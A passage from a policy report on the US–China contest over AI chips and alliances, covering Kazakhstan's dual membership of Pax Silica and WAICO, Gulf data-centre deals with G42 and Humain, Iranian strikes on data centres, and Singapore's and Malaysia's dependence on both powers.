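China could not easily replace the American part of this. If half of the $10 billion went on Nvidia's B300 chips at about $40,000 each, it would buy 125,000 of them. On Epoch AI's figures, each B300 does at least six times as much arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, so Kazakhstan would need about 750,000 Huawei chips to match them. Huawei will make only about 320,000 in 2026. The real order may be much smaller, but even an order a fifth of that size would take nearly half of Huawei's 2026 output of the chip.

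Dana Masalimova, the former Kazakh diplomat, told Chan and Tang that her country is in a "very precarious spot". Kazakhstan's position looks strong as long as the United States and China both want something from it. But its AI plans depend much more on one of them than its membership of both Pax Silica and WAICO suggests.

### The American warning

Kazakhstan's second signature alarmed officials in Washington. In August 2026, Reuters saw an undated draft of a State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. In a story published in The Jerusalem Post, Reuters reported that Kazakhstan was the only country then known to have joined both initiatives.

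The draft described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it said. It didn't name China or WAICO, but it urged governments to "choose deliberately". According to Reuters, the United States hoped to deny China resources for building the most advanced AI.

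Reuters could not find out when the State Department would send the letter, or whether officials would change it first. The department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". It's unclear whether the letter ever went out. But by late October the department was making a similar argument in public when it warned Pax Silica's members, through Chan and Tang, against "substantively engaging" in rival initiatives.

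That wording is softer than the draft's, in which Washington objected to membership itself, which would have applied to Kazakhstan. The public statement objects to substantive engagement and leaves American officials to decide what counts. They might accept a country that signed the WAICO agreement but never ratified it, but probably not one that hosted a WAICO research centre. The vagueness lets Washington preserve possible access to Kazakhstan's minerals without formally dropping its objection.

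American diplomats have also been less strict in practice than the draft suggests. On 1 August, two weeks before Reuters published its story, the US envoy Sergio Gor invited Bangladesh to join Pax Silica, even though Bangladesh has many Chinese-funded AI projects. In November, just before a meeting where Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI, it would have been awkward for the United States to punish a small country for talking to Beijing about AI.

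Chan and Tang's late-October report describes no penalty against Kazakhstan. It mentions the Nvidia-linked deal without any sign that the deal is in trouble, and Kazakhstan remains a signatory of the Pax Silica Declaration. Kazakhstan's absence from the first ten names on the San Francisco Declaration is weak evidence of punishment, since most other members were absent too. November's licence requirement covers several dozen countries and was not aimed at Kazakhstan in particular.

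A real penalty might be hard to recognise, however. The US government could penalise Kazakhstan without expelling it from anything, by taking longer over the licences for the data-centre valley or approving fewer chips, and could give a security reason unrelated to WAICO. Investors would notice the delay but might never learn its cause.

China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that it opposes politicising technology and that such pressure would "serve no one's interests". In October it called on the two powers to use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and said AI "should not be owned by major countries". WAICO's open terms support this message, but China's draft export controls are less consistent with it because they would let Beijing withhold some of its best unpublished models from the countries it invites to join WAICO.

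### What gives a swing country bargaining power

Kyle Chan, a China researcher at the Washington think tank Brookings, calls the countries that both powers are trying to win over "swing countries". He says Beijing has to court other countries because it is building a new coalition, while Washington already has a strong network of allies (cited in Chan and Tang). China's need for members gives undecided countries some bargaining power with both sides, because each loses something if a country joins the other.

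Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, has said that her country should be able to be "part of both" and choose the best system. How much bargaining power such countries have depends on what they can offer. Kazakhstan has minerals and electricity, and Indonesia has nickel and copper. But China dominates the processing of minerals as well as their supply, so Kazakh or Indonesian ore reduces American dependence on China only if someone outside China refines it. Refineries take years to build, and until they are running, the two countries' reserves give them less bargaining power than the size of those reserves suggests.

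Electricity is useful sooner because American data-centre companies face local opposition and overloaded grids at home. In October, San Francisco and Oakland imposed temporary bans on new data centres. A country with spare power and a friendly government can offer these companies a faster start. However, several Gulf states can make the same offer and have far more money of their own, so Kazakhstan can't demand too much in return.

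Wealth and military strength don't necessarily help. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, argue that countries such as Britain and Germany may have to align with the United States to secure data centres and chips, because they have no leading models of their own. In their view, such countries' access to advanced AI "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". Close allies also find it harder to threaten to leave. Kazakhstan can make that threat more credibly, at least for models and telecoms equipment, but not for large numbers of chips.

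New members weaken the position of existing ones. Chile and Argentina, both rich in minerals, joined Pax Silica in the same week as Kazakhstan. If they can supply what American companies need, losing Kazakhstan will matter less. The same is true on the Chinese side, because the first countries to sign gave WAICO credibility that a fortieth country will not add.

The United States could end the hedging most directly through its licensing rules, for example by refusing advanced chips to any country that ratifies the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan would then have to choose between a seat in a new organisation and the chips for its data-centre valley, and it would probably choose the chips. But the same rule would also affect Indonesia and Brazil, which are much larger markets. In response, they might buy whatever Huawei could sell them and rely more on Chinese models.

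A condition like that would work best in the next few years, while Huawei is still short of chips. Once China could fill an order the size of Kazakhstan's, an American refusal would mainly give Huawei the sale. Some experts told Chan and Tang that countries may not be able to choose freely for much longer. The first test for Kazakhstan will be whether American officials license the chips for its data centres, and whether their decision changes if Kazakhstan's parliament ratifies the WAICO agreement first.

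## The Emirates and Saudi Arabia: data centres in exchange for alignment

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are putting oil money into some of the largest data centres planned outside the United States, and want to fill them with American chips. To get the chips, the Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China, and both countries accepted security conditions and promised large investments in the United States. Progress has been slow, and in December 2026 the first 200 megawatts of Abu Dhabi's planned five gigawatts were still not in service. By then, Saudi Arabia's state AI company had released an Arabic model that a Chinese developer made for it.

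### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

G42 is the leading AI company in the Emirates. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it. In its early years G42 bought equipment from Huawei and held shares in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Those ties became a problem in 2023, when the United States began to require licences to export advanced chips to the Gulf. American officials worried that G42 might pass technology on to China.

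In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024, G42's investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board. G42 agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding agreement on security, which the American and Emirati governments helped shape.

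It is unclear how complete the break was. The German broadcaster DW, citing the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, reports that the Emirates severed all AI ties with China in 2023. But Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) suggests that G42's reported ties to Huawei may explain why the State Department was still uneasy about chip sales in 2025. K2 Think, a model that G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released that year, was built on Alibaba's Qwen, although the university has since trained its own base model. G42 seems to have given up Chinese hardware and shareholdings more thoroughly than Chinese models.

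### The terms for the Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus in May 2025. The plan was for five gigawatts of data centres, starting with one gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Five gigawatts is about twice Kenya's peak electricity demand. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, puts the full campus at a quarter of the Emirates' current electricity demand.

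The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster that G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. It is named after Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank that builds data centres in the United States.

The Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones.

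These promises came on top of a broader Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, more than twice what the Emirates produces in a year. It is unclear how much of that money would be new, since the US government already values Emirati investment in the country at over $1 trillion.

In May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies with data centres in the Emirates would get the rest. The split covers who owns the chips and reserves none of them for local users. OpenAI could serve customers in India from Abu Dhabi, and an Emirati ministry could rent from Microsoft or G42. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the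 most advanced models. But Oracle will be selling that capacity, and his statement doesn't show how much of it Emiratis will use.

### Which chips the United States approved

The Commerce Department did not approve the first large sale of chips to G42 until November 2025, reportedly after pressing the Emirates to fulfil their investment pledges. The approval covered up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, whereas G42 had wanted 100,000 a year. It came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

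Just Security calculates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that ratio, the campus would need 70,000 chips for its first 200 megawatts and about 1.75 million for the full five gigawatts. The approval therefore covered a small part of what the two presidents had announced, although OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies can bring their own chips.

American companies got chips into the Emirates more easily than G42 did. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it already had chips there equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, a model from 2020, and licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. It plans to spend about $15 billion in the country by the end of the decade. G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size by July 2026, according to Just Security.

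The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then removed most of the remaining obstacles for a short list of buyers. Its rule of July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, lets Emirati government agencies import advanced chips without a licence. It gives the same right to G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else in the Emirates, including other state-owned companies, still needs a licence. BIS also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment firm.

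Just Security describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the Emirates. Morgan Lewis is right about most Emirati companies, but Just Security's description is closer to the practical effect because the buyers on the list are planning the biggest data centres.

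G42's exemption lapses on 6 April 2027 unless G42 and Core42 "become U.S. companies" or BIS approves them again. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't define the phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, and Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. If G42 did become American, the Emirates would keep a strong local AI company, but the US government could give it orders directly.

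The approvals also drew accusations of favouritism. Before the November 2025 licences, Sheikh Tahnoun had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. MGX had used the venture's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify about the July rule. The timing makes the policy easier for a later administration or Congress to attack, though it doesn't prove that the payments influenced the licences.

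### Humain's deal with Nvidia

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, the state's main investment vehicle, launched Humain in May 2025, the day before Trump arrived in Riyadh. During the visit, Nvidia agreed to supply data centres of up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with 18,000 Blackwell chips. Humain later raised its goal to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. At Just Security's ratio of chips to power, these would need about 1.7 gigawatts. That is consistent with Humain's target of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, reported in the Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*.

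In November 2025 Humain received the same approval as G42, for up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, or about 6 per cent of the 600,000. Saudi Arabia had promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, and its crown prince raised the figure to almost $1 trillion on a visit to Washington that month. Some of the chips arrived in December 2025, and some government services were reportedly using them by the following summer.

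Humain has no exemption like G42's, so it still has to apply for licences. Just Security doubts that the United States can keep favouring the Emirates over Saudi Arabia and Israel. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become the model for other Gulf partners, but Qatar's November 2026 deal instead capped the number of chips.

| | Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW campus, with 1 GW for Stargate UAE; a reported 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | 1.9 GW by 2030; 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years |
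| Approved | Up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42 in November 2025; licence-free imports for G42 and other listed buyers since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for Humain in November 2025 |
| Delivered | A first batch for G42 by July 2026; separate shipments to Microsoft | Some Blackwell chips in December 2025 |
| Running | Nothing yet at the campus, where the first 200 MW are in commissioning; Microsoft's existing data centres | Some chips, reportedly serving government agencies |

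Licences only partly explain the gap between the first row and the last. Humain's executives gave few specifics when asked about their building plans on a popular Saudi podcast in May 2026. Even before the war with Iran, Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applications over training new models, and the Emirati AI minister described his country's programme as a measured expansion that would not blindly outpace demand. A country that mainly wants to run finished models needs fewer chips and can add them as demand grows.

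### Iranian attacks on data centres

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces, and data centres were among its first targets. On 1 March, "objects" struck an Amazon data centre in the Emirates and started a fire, as Semafor reported in *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). Within weeks, attacks had damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain.

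In the same month, Iran's Revolutionary Guard declared that facilities connected with 18 American technology companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and Cisco, were legitimate targets, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed its location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

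After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iran said it had hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again. Satellite images showed damage to two of them, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the first strike. An Emirati bank or hospital that kept its data in the country to avoid foreign interference would have exposed it to the risk of such strikes.

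The war has led the Emirates to revise its plans for the Abu Dhabi campus, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre site. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Reuters couldn't establish how this would affect the cost or timetable. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned".

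The first phase seems to be close to schedule. G42 had promised 200 megawatts in 2026. In December, its subsidiary Khazna finished the two buildings that will provide this capacity and began commissioning, which means testing power, cooling and computers before customers can use them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Service could therefore slip into 2027, but not by much if the tests go well. The buildings' completion also doesn't show how many chips are inside.

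The war's larger effect may be on future projects. An analysis in Just Security models the economics of a 100-megawatt data centre. Before the war, connecting one took about 22 months in the Emirates and two years in the United States. With a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of capital spending a year, returns in the Emirates fell below those in the United States in the model. Insurance at that rate would cost about $150 million a year for a project the size of Stargate UAE.

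Investors have been calmer than this calculation might suggest. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) found that they expected companies to spread data over more locations, Europe to gain and the Emirates to stay active. Amazon has since promised up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia by 2028, and Microsoft has scheduled a new Saudi cloud region for November 2026. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that has received Emirati funding, argues that Iran failed to frighten investors away because the region's advantages are unchanged. That may be true of companies already committed to the Gulf, but a company choosing its first site abroad has less reason to accept the risk. Amazon's 50 megawatts is also small beside the 8 to 10 gigawatts that the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are planning between them.

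### What the United States gains and risks

American cloud companies are short of sites with enough electricity, and the Gulf states can offer power and money. Before the war, the region's attractions were available power and capital, helpful regulation and strong political ties to the United States, according to a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish*. Gulf money also pays for data centres in the United States, so the deals can add to American capacity as well as move some of it abroad.

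Supporters add that a Gulf state without American chips would buy Huawei's, but Huawei's limited output made that threat weaker than it sounded. By the same comparison as for Kazakhstan's data centres, matching the 35,000 Blackwell chips in G42's first licence would take about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output of the Ascend 950DT. Huawei could have supplied a pilot project, and perhaps much more by 2030. The United States was therefore guarding against a future rival at a time when it could have held out for stricter terms.

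China might also gain access to the chips. Renting them remotely is easier than smuggling them out of a guarded campus, where the operators would notice thousands of missing processors. Just Security warned in July that the new rule had removed the limits on Chinese remote access, because those limits were conditions of licences that G42 no longer needed.

The worldwide rule that BIS issued in November addresses much of this by requiring a data centre in Abu Dhabi to obtain a licence before it provides Chinese companies with more compute than about 200 B300s. The July rule had already specified that an approved buyer remains subject to controls on end uses and end users. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected what he called "inaccurate" commentary on the July rule, and his company maintains that the Emirates' new status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to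 raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Core42 profits from the rule, so inspections by American officials would be better evidence, and BIS does have an export control officer in the Emirates.

Moving compute abroad creates risks even if no Chinese customer uses it. Stargate UAE will run some of the most capable American models, so their weights may sit on servers outside the United States, where American authorities have less power to investigate a theft. The servers are also within range of missiles. Spreading them across more sites and adding air defences would limit the damage from one strike, but each extra site needs its own guards, power and cooling. Keeping the newest weights in the United States and serving the models to the Gulf over the internet would be safer, but customers would lose some of the speed and local control they are paying for.

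The hosts could also gain leverage. Just Security argues that the administration gave away control over compute without any visible new concession on the Emirates' relations with China or Russia. A government that supplies the land, the power and part of the capital for American AI services can expect Washington to listen to its requests. But Nvidia's chips age quickly, and the United States can withhold the next generation. American companies will also operate much of the capacity, and G42 has to satisfy BIS again by April 2027.

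American officials have more leverage than Abu Dhabi while the campus is at 200 megawatts. If G42 and its American partners expand it to five gigawatts, refusing new chips to Abu Dhabi would also hurt OpenAI, Oracle and their customers, which would make the threat harder to carry out.

### Humain's Chinese model

On 3 September 2026, Humain released humain-m3, a large language model for Arabic. It is based on MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model for programming, AI agents, and work with text and images that the Shanghai company MiniMax published in June. *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026) gives its size as 428 billion parameters. Like most large Chinese models, it is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and is therefore cheaper to run.

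The new model builds on MiniMax-M3, which already had general skills, by continuing its pre-training, the same training that produced the original, on over a trillion tokens of Arabic text. This changes the model much more deeply than a short round of fine-tuning and costs far less than training one from scratch. Stored at half a byte per parameter, the result takes up 214 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a single B300, so a Saudi ministry could keep a copy on a small server of its own.

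According to Xinhua, Humain commissioned humain-m3 from MiniMax, which developed it, rather than downloading the Chinese model and adapting it itself. Humain may therefore need MiniMax's engineers for the next version, or Saudi staff who have learned to do the work. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst quoted by Liu, sees the project as a new stage for Chinese developers, who used to reach foreign markets mainly through finished applications and paid online access.

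Both countries' published limits leave room for more cooperation of this kind. The new model has far fewer parameters than the two trillion at which China's draft export controls would apply. Training it on a trillion tokens of Arabic would take at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations by a standard estimate (six times parameters times tokens), about a fortieth of the draft's threshold of 10²⁶. MiniMax might want to use Humain's Nvidia chips for a successor, and American rules let a data centre provide up to 200 B300s to Chinese companies without a licence. Those chips could do that much training in about five months at a typical rate, and considerably faster for a mixture of experts.

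No American official appears to have objected publicly to humain-m3. The State Department's autumn warning to Pax Silica's members didn't mention Humain, and Saudi Arabia has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Chan and Tang describe both the Chinese-based platform and the Nvidia deal, and give no sign that one has put the other at risk. American officials could still count the model against Humain when it next applies for chips.

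Humain has made sure to have American partners for models too. A day before the release, The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026) reported that Humain would host open-weight models from the American start-up Reflection AI. In July Humain had agreed to build computing infrastructure for the Canadian developer Cohere and to work with it on models for companies and governments, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere join forces on AI infrastructure* (2026). In August it began selling Saudi companies a packaged system with chips from AMD, Nvidia's American rival. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, presents the kingdom as a future AI leader in Martin (2026), *The 'Switzerland' of AI*. The comparison with Switzerland fits Humain's choice of models better than its chips, which are nearly all American.

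The Emirates made a stricter commitment, agreeing to cut their AI ties with China, but K2 Think, which is built on Alibaba's Qwen, came out four months after the May 2025 deal. Its developers could download Qwen's weights from a public website without an agreement with Alibaba. A promise to avoid Chinese partners is hard to apply to a file anyone can download, whereas Humain's contract with MiniMax is clearly a partnership.

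Both governments accepted American terms for chips because no other supplier could fill their data centres. They could choose models from American, Canadian and Chinese developers, all of which run on Nvidia's chips. The known licence conditions protect the chips and limit who may use them, but they don't restrict whose models the owners may run. Unless the United States adds such a restriction, a Gulf company can meet every American hardware requirement and still commission its next model from a developer in Shanghai.

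## Singapore and Malaysia: dependence on both suppliers

Singapore and Malaysia both depend on American chips and do much of their AI business with China. Singapore's national language model has a version built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Chinese customers use about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity. The two governments have aligned themselves differently, with Singapore a founding signatory of Pax Silica and Malaysia a founding signatory of WAICO. In November 2026, the US government nevertheless imposed the same licence requirement for advanced chips on companies in both countries.

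### SEA-LION and its move to Qwen

SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages In One Network, is a family of open-weight models from AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme. It covers 11 languages, including Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Burmese and Khmer. The project began in 2023 because mainstream models favoured English, according to Computer Weekly, which notes that Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4 often struggle with the region's less documented languages.

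AI Singapore built the third generation of SEA-LION on Meta's Llama and on Gemma, Google's open-weight family. In November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with help from Alibaba's engineers. TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025) reports that Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Meta listed eight supported languages for Llama 3.1, of which only Thai is native to Southeast Asia. A model already trained on some Burmese and Khmer needs less extra training, so the switch makes sense on technical grounds alone.

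AI Singapore also kept using American models. *AI Singapore*, published by Google DeepMind, describes another fourth-generation SEA-LION model, built on Google's Gemma 3 with help from the company's researchers and cloud service. AI Singapore's list, *SEA-LION v4*, also includes a version based on Apertus, an open model from Switzerland. Google and Alibaba both have a commercial reason to help, because developers who build on SEA-LION get used to the model underneath it.

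AI Singapore adapted Qwen in two stages. It first continued the model's pre-training, as MiniMax did with Arabic for Humain, on text in English and the region's languages, including 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. It then trained the model to follow instructions using about 8 million question-and-answer pairs, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*. The team kept Qwen's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. If Qwen cuts a Khmer word into many small pieces, SEA-LION does too, which makes Khmer slower and more expensive to process than English.

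Estimated the same way as for Humain's model, training on the regional text took about 2 × 10²² operations. A cluster of 64 H100s could do that in about nine days. Alibaba's original training used 360 times as many tokens. Computing power is therefore a small part of the cost of moving to a new base model. Collecting good text in Lao or Burmese takes much longer, but AI Singapore can reuse the text with Gemma, Apertus or any other base model.

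AI Singapore has stayed with Alibaba for an updated model. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes a version built on the newer Qwen3.6, this time without further pre-training. The team instead used logit distillation, which trains a model to match another model's probabilities for each possible next token, not just its final answers.

### What the test results show

In late 2025, the first Qwen-based version of AI Singapore's language model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025) refers to a "significant improvement in multilingual accuracy".

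The ranking compares finished models, so it doesn't show how much the regional training improved Qwen3-32B, or how much of the gain over older SEA-LION models came from a better base. AI Singapore also maintains SEA-HELM and ran the evaluation itself. The ranking leaves out larger open models and doesn't show how SEA-LION compares with ChatGPT. A hospital in Hanoi would learn more by testing SEA-LION, an unmodified Qwen and a closed model on the same Vietnamese questions.

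It would also want to test for political slant, because SEA-LION could inherit Qwen's. It could start with questions about the South China Sea, where Vietnam, Malaysia, the Philippines and Brunei all dispute China's claims.

Use of the model so far looks modest. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version had about 1,300 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, though one download can serve many people. Singapore therefore depends little on Alibaba, and it has the Gemma version as an alternative.

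### Singapore's alignment with Washington

Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025, a few weeks after AI Singapore released the Qwen version. The following month, an opposition member of parliament asked what the government was contributing to the initiative and which Singaporean companies were involved. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) replied without naming any contributions or companies. It called the declaration non-binding and pointed to possible opportunities in advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure.

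On 9 September 2026, MDDI (2026) told parliament that Singapore had been invited to join WAICO and would consider the invitation alongside its other ties with China. This contradicts some online lists, which count Singapore as a member too. Chan and Tang reported in late October that Singapore was still considering the invitation.

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thinks joining WAICO would give Singapore more say in AI governance standards if the organization turns out to be independent and does substantial work. Other analysts warn that the United States might respond with technology sanctions, according to Yam News' *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織* (2026). Singapore avoids that risk by putting off a decision, and it can still accept the invitation later.

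In mid-November, Singapore moved closer to the United States by signing the San Francisco Declaration. Combs reported the signing on 16 November. On the same day, the US Commerce Department announced that companies in Singapore would need licences for advanced chips.

Singapore's government responded by offering more cooperation. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said it could help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Josephine Teo, the digital minister, who was in San Francisco when the news broke, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

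On 17 November Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls. CNA's *Arrangements in place to continue access to advanced US chips amid cutback* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to work out practical arrangements for Singapore's users. This commits them to negotiate but does not give Singapore an exemption, so the article's title is more reassuring than its content supports.

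Singapore cooperated with the United States, but days before the rule its authorities complained that their American counterparts had given them little information or help with Singapore's own inquiry into Megaspeed and other companies.

Wong also argued that the damage would be manageable because most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go on to other countries, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026). Nvidia's accounts support his argument. In the year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of its revenue, but less than 2 per cent of its shipments went there. These figures help explain American suspicion, since chips are harder to trace when companies in Singapore pay for far more of them than they install there.

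As in Brazil, American companies don't need licences. That exemption covers OpenAI, which opened a laboratory in Singapore in May 2026, and Anthropic, which opened an office there in October. It also lets Singaporean companies keep renting advanced chips locally from Amazon or Microsoft.

### Malaysia's three-day Huawei project

On 19 May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that her country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend chips on a national scale. Malaysia planned to deploy 3,000 of them by 2026, along with a model from DeepSeek. Six days earlier, the US government had warned that using Ascend chips in any country might violate American export rules.

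David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, presented the announcement as proof that the complete Chinese stack had arrived abroad. The next day, the deputy minister's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. Malaysia's trade ministry then said the project was private and that the government had neither developed nor endorsed it. Huawei told Bloomberg it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

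The timing suggests that Malaysia retreated under American pressure, though it is also possible that an official mistook a private company's plan for a government programme. Either way, Malaysia gave up little computing power. The 3,000 chips would have been less than a tenth of the number in the first American licence for G42 in Abu Dhabi, and each would have been much slower.

### Chip permits and the trade agreement

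Bloomberg reported in early July 2025 that American officials were drafting restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand to prevent smuggling to China. Later that month, Malaysia introduced its own permits. They cover high-performance American AI chips that companies export from Malaysia or move through it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026).

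*Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) shows two gaps in the permit rule. Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips, so it has no complete record of which chips should still be in the country. It also doesn't require data centres to disclose who uses their machines.

*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Malaysia's permit rule never applied to the chips if they stayed in the building. If Alibaba used them to develop Qwen, American chips in Johor helped produce the Chinese models that AI Singapore adapts.

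In October 2025, President Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur. The United States agreed to hold its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19 per cent. In return, Malaysia accepted several clauses that go further than anything in the Pax Silica Declaration:

- It would align with American export controls, including those the United States adopts alone, and make sure that Malaysian companies don't undermine them or supply what American companies no longer can.
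- It would consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement that jeopardises essential American interests.
- If it signed a preferential trade agreement with a country that jeopardises those interests, the United States could end the deal and put its higher tariffs back.

The agreement takes effect only after both governments confirm that their legal procedures are complete. The clause on export controls would then require Malaysia to follow rules it has no part in writing, without requiring the United States to supply any chips.

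### Malaysia's data centres and their Chinese customers

Malaysia approved 1.25 billion ringgit (about $300 million) of data-centre investment in 2021. In the first nine months of 2026 it approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) for data centres and cloud computing, or 35 per cent of all approved investment, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa 2026). Growth had already slowed somewhat before the American rule. Teoh puts the total for the first half of the year at 95.8 billion ringgit, which leaves less than 28 billion for the third quarter. However, approvals vary a lot from quarter to quarter, so the drop may not be significant.

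Many of the approved projects have not been built. The government counts 117 approved projects, with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, while Teoh puts the country's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. A former project manager in Shanghai told Mustaffa that operators reserve much more electricity than they need, because a low long-term price can be worth more than the penalty for not using the power. He thought up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never come into use because of the new rule.

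People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. Nvidia already bars its cloud partners from selling more than 49 per cent of their services to Chinese customers. In a data centre with 100 megawatts of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, that share would be about 17,000 chips, based on the ratio of chips to power in the Gulf projects. The new American rule allows far fewer without a licence, about 200 of the B300 model, which would need only 0.6 megawatts.

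Only part of the Chinese business is at risk. Malaysian data centres also host ordinary cloud services for social media and online shops, many of which don't need advanced chips, and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems. Operators that planned to rent out thousands of chips for Chinese AI training have the most to lose.

Lenders reacted before the US government had announced the rule. By 13 November, when the Megaspeed scandal was in the news and Jensen Huang was no longer Nvidia's chief executive, banks had paused about half of the financing deals for new data centres in Malaysia, executives told Teoh. They expected delays of up to six months. "If the GPUs can't come in, you can't even offer any compute," one investment banker said.

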